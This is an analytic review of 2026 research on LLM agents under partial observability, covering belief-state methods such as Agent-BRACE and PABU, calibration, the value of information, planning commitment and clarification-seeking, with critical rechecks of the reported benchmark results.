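*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) stores a record of progress instead of a general summary. At each step the model names the stage it has reached, such as finding an object, and decides whether to keep the latest observation. A program adds a list of the actions already tried during that stage. Jiang and colleagues note that this record is "not a probabilistic estimate" of the hidden state. Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, against 65.4% for the best earlier agent, a gain of 15.6 percentage points, or 23.9% in relative terms.

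The record itself may account for little of that. On ALFWorld, a small model that kept its full history scored 48.5% after training on every action in successful runs. It scored 80.5% after training only on the actions that advanced the task, and 84.5% when Jiang and colleagues replaced the unhelpful actions with useful ones. Switching from the full history to PABU's record raised the score to 90.0%. So 36 of the 41.5 points gained came from better training actions. The record also halved the text the model had to read.

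### Agent-BRACE

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, argue that summaries like these reduce the belief to a single best guess. That is a little unfair to ABBEL, whose graded beliefs had to list every remaining possibility, but nothing in ABBEL's general prompt requires the model to say how sure it is. Agent-BRACE does require it. It uses two language models, one to write the belief and one to act:

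1. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the latest observation.
2. It writes a new list of claims, one fact to a line, and gives each claim one of seven certainty labels. Its prompt forbids plans and recommendations.
3. The policy model reads the goal, the new belief and the latest observation, and chooses an action. It never sees the earlier history.
4. The environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats.

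ReflAct also has an agent describe its situation before acting, but it keeps the transcript in the agent's context. In Agent-BRACE, the policy cannot use a fact missing from the belief unless the latest observation repeats it.

The labels follow a tradition that goes back to 1964, when the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed standard meanings for words like "probable". The prompt defines the labels mostly by the kind of evidence behind a claim.

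| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | It observed the fact this turn |
| Almost certain | It observed the fact earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it |
| Possible | It has not visited the place but has some reason to believe the claim |
| Unlikely | It has visited nearby rooms and found no support |
| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts the claim |
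| Unknown | It has no evidence |

In one cooking game, the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door to the south. The belief lists the south exit as "possible". After the agent opens the door, the label changes to "confirmed", while the cookbook's location stays "unknown". These labels preserve the distinction that the milk summary lost, but they are still coarse. In the tiger problem, a model could reasonably call a door "probably" safe after either one growl or two matching growls, but the agent should open it only after two matching growls.

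### Training the two models together

Both models start from the same small open model, either Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 4 billion. The belief model first learns the format by imitating beliefs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Reinforcement learning then trains the two models together. The policy earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is

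R = format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) ÷ 4

Format is zero for a badly structured belief, which cancels the rest. The other parts work as follows:

- **Tracking** is the share of new facts that the belief captures, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date. If an observation reveals four facts, the belief includes three of them, and one of its ten claims is stale, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
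- **Correctness** is the share of checkable claims that are right. A true claim with a badly chosen label earns half credit.
- **Diversity** is the entropy of the labels, which is highest when the belief uses all seven equally often.
- **Success** gives the belief credit when the run reaches its goal.

A separate language model judges tracking and correctness, and for correctness it reads the true state of the game.

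The diversity reward stops the model from calling everything "confirmed", but it doesn't depend on the evidence. An agent that had correctly observed every relevant fact would score zero for diversity, which would limit its total to 0.75, and it could earn more by expressing unfounded doubts.

### Results in text games

Singh and colleagues trained the agents on Quest, a set of TextWorld games with up to four rooms, and allowed 15 steps per game. They tested the agents on 200 games each of larger Quest, Treasure (finding an object in a maze) and Cooking, with up to 100 steps per game. Each cell gives the success rates on Quest, Treasure and Cooking, then the average.

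| Agent | 3-billion model (%) | 4-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.0 / 7.5 / 2.5, average 4.7 | 61.5 / 65.0 / 69.5, average 65.3 |
| Trained only to act | 56.0 / 67.5 / 51.5, average 58.3 | 74.0 / 72.5 / 75.5, average 74.0 |
| MEM1 | 29.5 / 30.0 / 52.5, average 37.3 | 61.5 / 63.5 / 10.0, average 45.0 |
| PABU | 73.0 / 72.5 / 33.0, average 59.5 | 82.2 / 73.5 / 32.5, average 62.7 |
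| Agent-BRACE | 78.5 / 81.5 / 58.5, average 72.8 | 88.0 / 81.0 / 69.0, average 79.3 |

With the smaller model, Agent-BRACE beat the agent trained only to act by 14.5 points and the next best, PABU, by 13.3. With the larger model, it beat the agent trained only to act by 5.3 points. Treating the 600 test games per agent as independent samples gives a range of about 0.5 to 10 points for that 5.3-point lead.

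The larger model did not gain from Agent-BRACE on Cooking. It won 69.0% of those games with Agent-BRACE, compared with 75.5% when trained only to act and 69.5% with no training. It also took an average of 44.6 steps with Agent-BRACE, compared with 31.9 when trained only to act.

The labels seem to matter. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the averages fell to 68.3% and 65.3%. Replacing the belief model with a summariser lowered them much further, to 39.4% and 45.3%, but the summariser was not trained for the task. It is fairer to compare the summariser with a version that kept the labels but did not train the belief model alongside the policy. That version averaged 51.3% and 56.7%, so labelled claims scored 11 or 12 points higher than the summary, and joint training added more than 20 points.

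On ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE with the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 30.7% of the time, against 27.9% for the agent trained only to act and 24.3% for the untrained model. Agents that learned from outcomes have passed 90% on ALFWorld with smaller models. One possible cause of Agent-BRACE's lower score is that neither its belief model nor its policy receives the agent's last action, which is required to apply Bayes' rule. TextWorld often repeats the action in its reply, as in "You open plain door". ALFWorld answers a failed command with "Nothing happens", so neither model can tell from the reply which command failed.

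A good label also has no effect if the policy ignores it. In another cooking game, the agent carries the cookbook, but its belief marks the required preparation of an apple as "unknown" because it has not read the book. Its next action is to slice the apple. Either the belief was wrong about the book, or the policy guessed when it could have looked up the answer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

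An agent's probability labels are well calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the claims it calls 75% likely are true. A common test of probability estimates is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Calling a claim 75% likely scores 0.06 if the claim is true and 0.56 if it is false. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

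Singh and colleagues gave each label a number, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown", and had a language model judge which claims were true. The 4-billion-parameter model's Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of a Quest game to 0.28 by step 14. Read as probabilities in this way, the labels still did worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The paper incorrectly describes 0.28 as below that baseline.

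Much of the problem comes from scoring "unknown" as a probability of 0, which means that a claim is certainly false, not that there is no evidence. The judge found 68% of the "unknown" claims true early on and 54% later, so each one added 0.68 and then 0.54 to the score on average. Treating "unknown" as 50% would have added 0.25. Some of these claims are also hard to judge true or false. "The location of the cookbook is unknown" describes the agent's ignorance, so it can be true wherever the cookbook is.

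The strongest labels were reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims true. The improvement in the score during a game is harder to attribute to better judgement. As the agent saw more of the world, the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%, and claims about things in plain view are easy to get right. That change would lower the score, which counts as an improvement, even if the agent's guesses about unseen things never got better.

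Singh and colleagues consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence, because a doubtful agent keeps exploring. That is reasonable when a wrong move can't be undone. But when mistakes do little harm, an agent wastes steps by rechecking what it already has good reason to believe.

### Computing the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder use a program, the Belief-State Engine, instead of the language model to update beliefs. The program stores every possible state, along with the transition and observation probabilities. After each step it applies Bayes' rule and writes the new probabilities into a fresh prompt. The prompt also contains a fixed description of the task, but no log, so any two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt.

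They prove that an agent built this way chooses actions based only on the belief, so standard POMDP theory applies to it. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the language model chooses well. The engine also needs a correct model of the environment and a manageable number of states. Ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have about ten trillion possible arrangements, so a full table is impractical even for a modest house.

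Chattopadhayay and Halder found that GPT-4o did better in their tiger experiment with the exact belief than with only the latest growl. They also tested a version that kept its own belief in prose. It opened a door immediately every time and did no better than the version that saw only the latest growl. They conclude that the benefit comes from having a probabilistic belief and not just any record. But the prose agent never listened again, so it never had two growls to combine. The test showed a failure to gather information and gives little evidence about whether the model could have updated its belief correctly.

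The second task, an attack on a simulated network of six machines, has 64 possible states. The average return was −2.8 with the engine, 7.9 with the prose belief and −5.4 with only the latest observation, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the three. The Brier score, summed over all 64 states, was 0.78 for the prose agent and 0.91 for the engine (lower is better). If the model is correct, no method can beat exact updating on average from the same evidence, so the prose agent may have gathered more useful evidence.

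Chattopadhayay and Halder's results do not support their claim that "no amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically." The log determines the belief, as they accept, so a model that reasons correctly can calculate it, and a model that can run code could use the same program. Their argument does show that an agent reading a log may react to irrelevant differences in wording. They promise in the abstract six comparison methods, ten ablations and a repeat with an open model, but their budget covered only two methods and three ablations, all with GPT-4o. They did not test chain-of-thought or ReAct, the methods that reason over text.

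### Facts that depend on each other

A list of separate claims can leave out how they are related. Suppose someone put the milk and the eggs away together, either in the fridge or in the cupboard. A belief might list each item as "possible" in each place. An agent that finds the milk in the fridge can infer where the eggs are only if the belief also records that the two are together. Agent-BRACE's format allows such a claim, but neither the prompt nor the reward requires one.

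Separate claims in the same belief can also contradict each other. In the pantry example, which Singh and colleagues present as correct handling of uncertainty, the shelf has nothing on it, according to the game's text. In one line of the belief, the shelf is "currently empty as observed", but in another, it is unknown whether the shelf contains any items.

The agent in *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps eight complete hypotheses side by side, so one can put both the milk and the eggs in the fridge while another puts both in the cupboard. It stores each hypothesis as a list of numbers with a weight, and keeps a shared record of the evidence. When a result arrives, the network compares it with what each hypothesis predicted and revises the hypotheses accordingly.

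LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5% for PABU and 30.5% for Agent-BRACE. It completed 86.0% without the separate hypotheses and 80.0% when its policy received no belief as input, so most of its success comes from other parts of the training. LAMB's beliefs are numbers that people cannot read. A developer can find the contradiction about the shelf in a text belief, but would need other tools to find one in LAMB's beliefs.

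### What the designers have to supply

Agent-BRACE's developers had to decide in advance what a belief should cover: the agent's location, the connections between rooms, the state of objects, the inventory and progress towards subgoals. When Singh and colleagues removed the prompt's game-specific structure and the imitation stage, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 79.3% to 69.3%. This is below the 74.0% of the agent trained only to act, though they call the drop moderate. At least with this model, Agent-BRACE's advantage depends on the game-specific structure and imitation stage together.

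Training also relies on a judge that knows the true state, which a game can supply but a live website or a hospital generally cannot. Without the two judged rewards, the average was 75.3%, so most of the lead over the agent trained only to act disappeared. Quest fell from 88.0% to 72.0%, while Cooking rose from 69.0% to 82.0%. The judged rewards may have led the model to focus on facts that matter little in a recipe, or results may vary a lot between training runs. ABBEL's reconstruction grader and ReBel's check of beliefs against the next observation do not need the true state. Ding and colleagues still use facts from the simulator to train LAMB, but not to run it.

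### Strong models and long histories

A capable model may be able to track the situation from the full history. In Ding and colleagues' own comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks with the full history and no special training, five points more than LAMB. LAMB did better on ScienceWorld, with 83.5% to Gemini's 72.5%.

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the question with three recent models. Their system, PoS, keeps a written belief about objects, their states and the relations between them, with a confidence for each state and relation. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. The model checks each update for contradictions, and the system steps in when the agent stops making progress. The table compares PoS with the full history on ALFWorld and on a set of 103 software faults to diagnose.

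| Model | ALFWorld, full history | ALFWorld, PoS | Faults, full history | Faults, PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 88.8% | 24.3% | 38.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 36.9% | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 32.0% | 49.5% |

For GLM-5.3, the ALFWorld gain is five tasks out of 134. Without the help for stalled runs, PoS scored 92.5% there, slightly below the full history, so the written belief alone may add nothing for that model. Shortening the history did not reliably help either. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, none of the other memory methods that Luo and colleagues tried with GLM-5.3 outperformed the plain log.

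In fault diagnosis, by contrast, even the strongest of these models did better with a written belief. GLM-5.3 solved 18 more cases with PoS, and it kept most of that gain without the check for contradictions. A diagnosing agent has to weigh incomplete evidence for several explanations, whereas an ALFWorld agent mainly has to remember what it has seen, which a strong model can look up in the log. However, with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about five times as many tokens per fault as the full history.

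## When to look first and how far ahead to commit

An agent with an accurate belief still has to decide whether to act on it now or first look again or ask a question. If it acts, it also has to choose how many steps to commit to before it next checks its assumptions. Looking too rarely leads to wrong turns, and looking too often wastes steps and money. The value of information allows a direct comparison of these losses.

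### What an observation is worth

Let b be the agent's present belief and bₒ its belief after it observes o. The value of information is

VOI = Σₒ Pr(o | b) maxₐ Q(bₒ, a) − maxₐ Q(b, a)

The first term is the value of the agent's best action once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of its best action without the answer. If the agent updates its belief correctly, the difference is never negative, because the agent could always ignore what it learns. Looking is worthwhile when the difference exceeds the value the agent gives up by looking.

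Information gain is a different quantity, although the two often go together:

IG = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | b) H(bₒ)

H is entropy, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Information gain measures how much uncertainty an answer removes, whether or not that uncertainty matters to the task.

Suppose some keys are equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether they are in the top four drawers gains 1 bit, because either answer leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits. Asking whether they are in drawer 1 gains only 0.54 bits on average. A "yes", which comes one time in eight, leaves no uncertainty, but a "no" leaves seven drawers, or 2.81 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits.

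Suppose the agent can open just one drawer, and earns 10 points if the keys are in it. Without asking, it expects 1.25 points. If it asks only the first question, it then guesses among four drawers and expects 2.5 points. If it asks only the second, it learns where the keys are one time in eight and otherwise guesses among seven drawers, so it also expects 2.5 points. Each question therefore adds 1.25 points, though the first yields nearly twice as much information. The first question is better if the agent can keep asking, because it can always find the keys with three halving questions, while asking about one drawer at a time takes 4.4 questions on average. If the task is to carry the whole chest upstairs, neither question is worth asking, because no answer would change what the agent does.

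Exact action values are rarely available, so designers of LLM agents use substitutes, such as a fixed rule about how much to assume, a threshold on the model's stated confidence, or information gain.

### Cautious and bold planning

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two fixed rules. A cautious agent plans using only facts from its instructions or observations. Its plan often goes just far enough to reach an unexplored room, and then it plans again. A bold agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

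They tested each rule in two forms. In one, called direct planning, the model writes the actions itself. In the other, the model describes the problem in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, and a conventional solver finds the plan. The PDDL files in this experiment list facts as true and cannot record that a door is probably there.

Huang and colleagues' version of Coin Collector has nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. The shortest route averages about three moves. In some runs the bold agents, but never the cautious ones, also received ten statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of problems. The researchers calculated these statistics from the 100 test problems themselves, so they were exactly right.

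The table averages the results for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A failed attempt is usually a plan that ends in a move the environment rejects. The hybrids combine the two rules.

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold planner, no statistics | 99% | 2.80 | 3.8 |
| Bold planner, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
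| Fixed hybrid planner, with statistics | 100% | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| Free hybrid planner, with statistics | 100% | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| Cautious PDDL agent | 92% | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| Bold PDDL agent, no statistics | 91% | 2.96 | 4.2 |
| Bold PDDL agent, with statistics | 90% | 2.08 | 3.3 |

Cautious and bold agents had almost the same success rate. Simple search programs with no language model also solved every problem, so the test mainly measures efficiency. With good statistics, bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than cautious ones. Without statistics, a bold planner made only 0.6 fewer calls per problem and failed 2.8 more times.

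By these figures, a bold planner with statistics makes 1.8 fewer model calls but fails 1.5 more times, so it is the better choice if avoiding a failure is worth less than about 1.2 model calls. Without statistics, the threshold is about 0.2 calls. In Coin Collector, a rejected move sets the agent back very little, because the agent stays where it is and learns that there is no door. Acting on an assumption is therefore a low-risk way to look, and such a step is not misaligned just because the assumption turns out to be wrong.

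The same plan could be a serious mistake where actions can't be undone. FLARE avoids this by taking only one action before it searches again, but a bold planner relies on the environment to stop it. Huang and colleagues recommend cautious planning for automated laboratory work and bold planning for browsing a familiar website, though they tested neither.

The 40% saving also reflects two causes, boldness and information that only the bold agents had. Boldness alone saved direct planners about 13%. Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even choosing which visible door to try first. In a POMDP, that choice is just sensible use of a belief. An agent that used the statistics to decide where to look, but still looked before relying on them, might get much of the saving with few failures. Huang and colleagues leave that agent to future work. Their count of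 calls also omits the length of the models' hidden reasoning, so it is an incomplete measure of computation.

The second environment was a modified ALFWorld with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers, and 15 objects in realistic places. It came with no statistics, so a bold agent had to rely on common sense about where things belong. Bold direct planners again made fewer calls and more failed attempts than cautious ones. Qwen3.8-27B solved every problem with either rule. It averaged 5.9 calls and 0.14 failed attempts per problem when cautious, and 3.7 calls and 2.7 failed attempts when bold. Gemini ran on only ten of these problems, and there the cautious planner made slightly fewer calls than the bold one.

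For the PDDL agents, caution did not even reduce failures. With DeepSeek, the cautious version failed 11.6 times per problem and solved 63%, while the bold version failed 10.7 times and solved 75%. The main difficulty seems to have been writing the formal description. In Coin Collector, for example, nearly all of the cautious DeepSeek agent's failures came from copying an old location into the PDDL file. A rule against assuming unseen facts does not prevent this error, because the agent has lost track of something it already saw.

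### Statistics treated as facts

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the statistics almost as facts. Bold PDDL agents were more likely to write a connection into the file when its stated percentage was higher. That alone is weak evidence, since an agent that must either include or omit a connection should include one that exists 86% of the time.

When the problem description listed every connection, so the agent already knew the answer, adding the statistics lowered the bold PDDL agent's accuracy from 100% to 94% with DeepSeek and from 98% to 91% with Gemini. Nearly all the extra failures were moves that contradicted the description. With the connections hidden, Gemini contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with the statistics and 0.47 times without them. DeepSeek and Qwen did not contradict known facts more often with the statistics.

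The experiment did not include false statistics, but *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar test. A 7-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent trained with group-in-group policy optimisation received a false hint about an object's location. The agent went to the named place first in every unseen game, and its score fell by 26.9 points. Going there first is reasonable if the agent has no reason to doubt the hint. But one wasted visit should rarely lose a game, so the size of the drop suggests the agent also searched badly afterwards.

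The hybrids limit the damage from bad guesses. A fixed hybrid starts bold and turns cautious after a set number of failures, while a free hybrid lets the model choose at each step. With direct planning, the fixed version failed about a third less often than the bold planner but used 0.3 more calls. The free version behaved much like the bold planner. Hybrids were less reliable with PDDL. DeepSeek's fixed version failed more often than either the cautious or the bold planner, mainly because it lost track of which room it was in.

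### Dead ends in a maze

An agent in Coin Collector usually discovers a wrong guess within a step or two, but in a maze it can go a long way before it learns that a route is blocked. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine models on grids of 19 by 21 squares. The model knows its own position and the goal's, and it sees the five-by-five area around each, along with everything it has already revealed. It picks one move at a time, for up to 400 moves.

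The second of the three layouts has an S-shaped corridor with shallow dead-end bays. Sandfuchs and colleagues call these bays "honeypots" and describe them as "locally plausible but ultimately fruitless detours". The table gives the average number of moves for the three most successful models, each with five worked examples in the prompt.

| | Single barrier | Corridor with bays | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
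| Shortest route | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 46 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28 | Never reached the goal | 50 |

The other six models did much worse. In the corridor with bays, four of them never reached the goal and the best succeeded in 31% of 13 runs, while random moves succeeded 3% of the time. In the maze, many models committed early to going straight up the middle, which looked shortest from what they could see but led away from the best route.

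Counting extra moves overstates the models' mistakes. An agent needs the whole map to be sure of finding the shortest route, so even an ideal agent would sometimes explore a dead end. Sandfuchs and colleagues did not run a standard search program under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how many of GPT-5's 19 extra moves in the corridor were avoidable.

The loops are clearer errors. Some models repeated the same moves for tens of steps, or for more than 100. The design contributed to this. The prompt contained only the latest move and map, so once a loop stopped revealing new squares, almost nothing in it showed that the agent was repeating itself. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because longer histories had also caused looping and distraction.

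### Confidence as a reason to stop looking

A common rule is to let an agent act when its stated confidence is high and make it check with a person when its confidence is low. This works only if the confidence is reliable when the agent acts. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a variant of chess in which any piece, not only the king, can secretly be the royal one. Capturing that piece wins the game. From the fourth turn, a player can silently transfer royal status to another piece, and again after 15 moves. On each turn, the model gives its move and probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is.

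The table counts captures where the model had put a probability of at least 0.5 on the captured piece being royal.

| Model | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The result for Flash-Lite held up across two batches of games, with 0 of 22 correct in the first and 1 of 40 in the second. The other samples are too small to rank the models reliably. Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated of 15 models in a separate benchmark that Joshi cites, so it is a poor guide to models in general.

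No model could have been expected to find the royal piece reliably. Against this opponent, none of the predictors Joshi tried clearly beat giving every opposing piece the same probability, not even a tracker with full access to the game's internal state. The right response was therefore to state low probabilities. On captures, Flash-Lite's Brier score was 0.14, worse than the 0.02 for equal probabilities.

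The results also do not show that false confidence caused bad moves. Capturing a piece is often good chess whether or not it is royal. In 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 74% of the captured pieces were on squares it had not named. The stated probability would still have badly misled a system that used it to decide when to check.

*MNIST-PRO* (2026) found a similar problem in a task where agents identify handwritten digits from partial views. The agents often answered after seeing little of the image, even though they could have looked at much more. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the digits are familiar, since part of a stroke can suggest a digit before the agent has seen enough to identify it.

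*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far. Several actions may be acceptable at one step, so "is this step correct?" often has no clear answer. The probability of success is well defined and easy to check afterwards, but the agent can't tell from a low value whether to look first, because the task may simply be hard.

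Whether an agent should look first depends on how much the answer could improve its choice, and even perfectly calibrated confidence does not determine that. An agent that is 85% sure in the tiger problem should listen again, while one that is only 12.5% sure in the drawer example should open a drawer immediately if asking a question lowers its score by more than 1.25 points.

### Asking the user

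Sometimes only the user has the missing information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model score its confidence in the action and its request uncertainty at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when this score reaches 0.5. A single confidence score could be low either because many shirts look alike or because the user never mentioned a colour, and the agent needs to ask the user only in the second case.

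Matsnev tested five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the tasks had details removed, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of those tasks, it received the full goal. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were needed) with recall (the share of vague tasks on which it asked).

The new method's average F1 was 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.46 on WebShop. The ALFWorld score was 73% higher than that of a ReAct agent with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than that of one that also kept its past scores in its history. But an agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is about the same as the new method's score on ALFWorld and well above its score on WebShop.

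Accuracy is a fairer measure here, since always asking would be right only half the time. It averaged 68% on ALFWorld and 49% on WebShop. On ALFWorld, the models could often tell that an object or destination was missing, but on WebShop only GLM-4.7, at 72%, did much better than chance. Even a complete shopping request leaves some details open, which may make vague requests harder to recognise.

The extra reporting may lower the success rate. Average success over all the benchmarks was 28.6% with the single score, 27.8% when the agent kept its past scores, and 27.0% with both numbers. Matsnev blames the longer prompt, because in some failed runs most of the agent's reasoning was about whether the goal was vague. But with roughly 2,500 runs per method, a gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

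Action confidence did not reliably predict failure either. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks. Combining its confidence scores across steps seemed to predict failure well on ALFWorld, but combining random numbers worked about as well, because the combined score mostly reflected the length of the run.

A fixed threshold also ignores the burden of asking and what the answer would change. A user who says "put a mug somewhere" may not care where it goes, in which case asking would have no value even though request uncertainty would be high. Average F1 was about the same at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 but much lower at 0.75. For GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of vague tasks on which the model asked a question from 48% to 4%.

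### Choosing where to look

Agents can also query the environment. *QuBE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this for ReAct agents. When a signal from the game suggests that the agent has gone wrong, the model generates a few questions about the situation. It answers some with the game's "look" and "inventory" commands, and others by rereading the transcript, for instance to list the containers it has already checked. It then writes a new thought based on the answers.

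QuBE solved 81% of ALFWorld tasks on the first try, compared with 57% for ReAct. The paper claims a 28-point gain over ReAct, but these scores differ by 24 points; 28 matches the gap between QuBE and Reflexion, which scored 53% on the first try. After ten tries, with written lessons from each failure, QuBE reached 96% and Reflexion 72%. In a manual check of 50 tasks, mistakes about the agent's own location fell from 16% with ReAct to none with QuBE. Over all ten tries, QuBE also used fewer model calls per task than Reflexion (134.5 against 174.0) because it wasted fewer on runs that had already gone wrong.

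QuBE's questions mostly recover facts that the agent has already seen. Align While Search (AWS) instead tries to choose the most informative place to look next. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, designed it after studying an agent trained on expert runs. In houses where the objects had moved, 84.5% of the agent's searches still resembled routes from its training. AWS takes over only while the agent is looking for an object, and no model needs further training:

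1. The model writes a few guesses about the household, such as that cabinets usually contain cups.
2. The program turns these guesses into a probability for each type of place.
3. For each of the most likely unsearched places, the model imagines what the agent might see there and revises the guesses and probabilities accordingly.
4. The program picks the place where the imagined observations reduce entropy the most on average.
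5. The agent looks there, and AWS updates the belief with the real observation.

AWS succeeded on 85.3% of unseen ALFWorld tasks when applied to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 81.3% for the best of the methods that rely on training. It scored lower than ReflAct, a prompting method, with both GPT-4 (90.0% against 93.3%) and Llama-70B (76.0% against 83.6%). Bae and colleagues list ReflAct's Llama-70B score as 60.5%, but that is its original score with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

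To find out which parts of AWS matter, they replaced the rule for choosing a place.

| How the agent chooses where to look | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Most likely place, beliefs never updated | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Most likely place, beliefs updated | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Tree search without information gain | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Information gain (AWS) | 87.4% | 13.8 |

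Most of the improvement over random search comes from a sensible first guess about where things are. Information gain adds 2.4 points over tree search and 5.0 over going to the most likely place, though it takes about two more steps than the latter. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, success was highest, at 84.3%, when information gain had no weight in the score.

If a check reveals only whether the object is there, the most likely place always has the highest information gain, or ties for it. Exact information gain would then lead the agent to the same places as the simpler rule, which is a reason to expect a small effect. The two rules can differ in AWS because a check also reveals other objects, which may change the guesses about the household, and because the model's estimates are rough. Bae and colleagues show that choosing a lower-ranked place reduces success, but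 the same would be true if places were ranked by probability.

ALFWorld may be a poor test of the benefits of clever searching. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, a fixed search order is enough to solve it, provided the agent notes one fact about each place it visits. Choosing what to observe should matter more where looking takes a lot of time or effort, or where one observation can rule out many possibilities.

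## Representing the better action without taking it

An agent can also choose badly even when its network seems to contain a correct evaluation of its options. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a simple program reading a model's internal activity could often identify the better action just as the model chose a worse one. They call this value-policy dissociation. If they are right, more accurate beliefs would not prevent these errors, because the correct evaluation has too little effect on the choice.

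### A probe that disagrees with the choice

Luo and colleagues studied the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their first environment is a five-by-five grid. The agent is given its own position and the goal's, but sees only the four neighbouring cells. The prompt lists every cell seen so far as free or blocked, so the model does not have to remember them. The 7B model reached the goal within 24 moves on 12.6% of 1,400 maps, compared with 54.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 58.1% for the 32B model. The 7B model alternated between the same two actions at some point in 81% of its runs, and the other two models did so in 33% and 42% of theirs. The second environment is WebShop, where the models' average rewards were between 0.25 and 0.51 on 1,502 tasks.

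As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. For GPT-OSS-20B, each list has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe estimates some quantity from them with a weighted sum:

v̂ = Wh + b

In the grid, h contains the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and v̂ contains four estimates, one for each direction. Researchers choose the weights W and b to fit examples with known answers, without changing the model. A weighted sum can do little computation, so a probe that works on new examples suggests that the activations already hold the quantity in an accessible form.

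Luo and colleagues define the value of a move by the number of steps that would remain after it, on a map that treats every unseen cell as free:

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

Here sₐ is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route between them. Suppose the goal is three cells above the agent, and the cell directly above the agent is blocked. Moving right leaves four steps and moving down leaves six, so their values are −4 and −6. Counting rows and columns while ignoring obstacles would give four steps for both. The probe did well even where this simpler count is wrong.

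WebShop has no such map, so Luo and colleagues had the model continue 40 times from each of several product clicks and averaged the final rewards for each click. The probe compared the activations for two products on the page and predicted which click had the higher average reward.

| Model | Both right | Probe right, choice wrong | Choice right, probe wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
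| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

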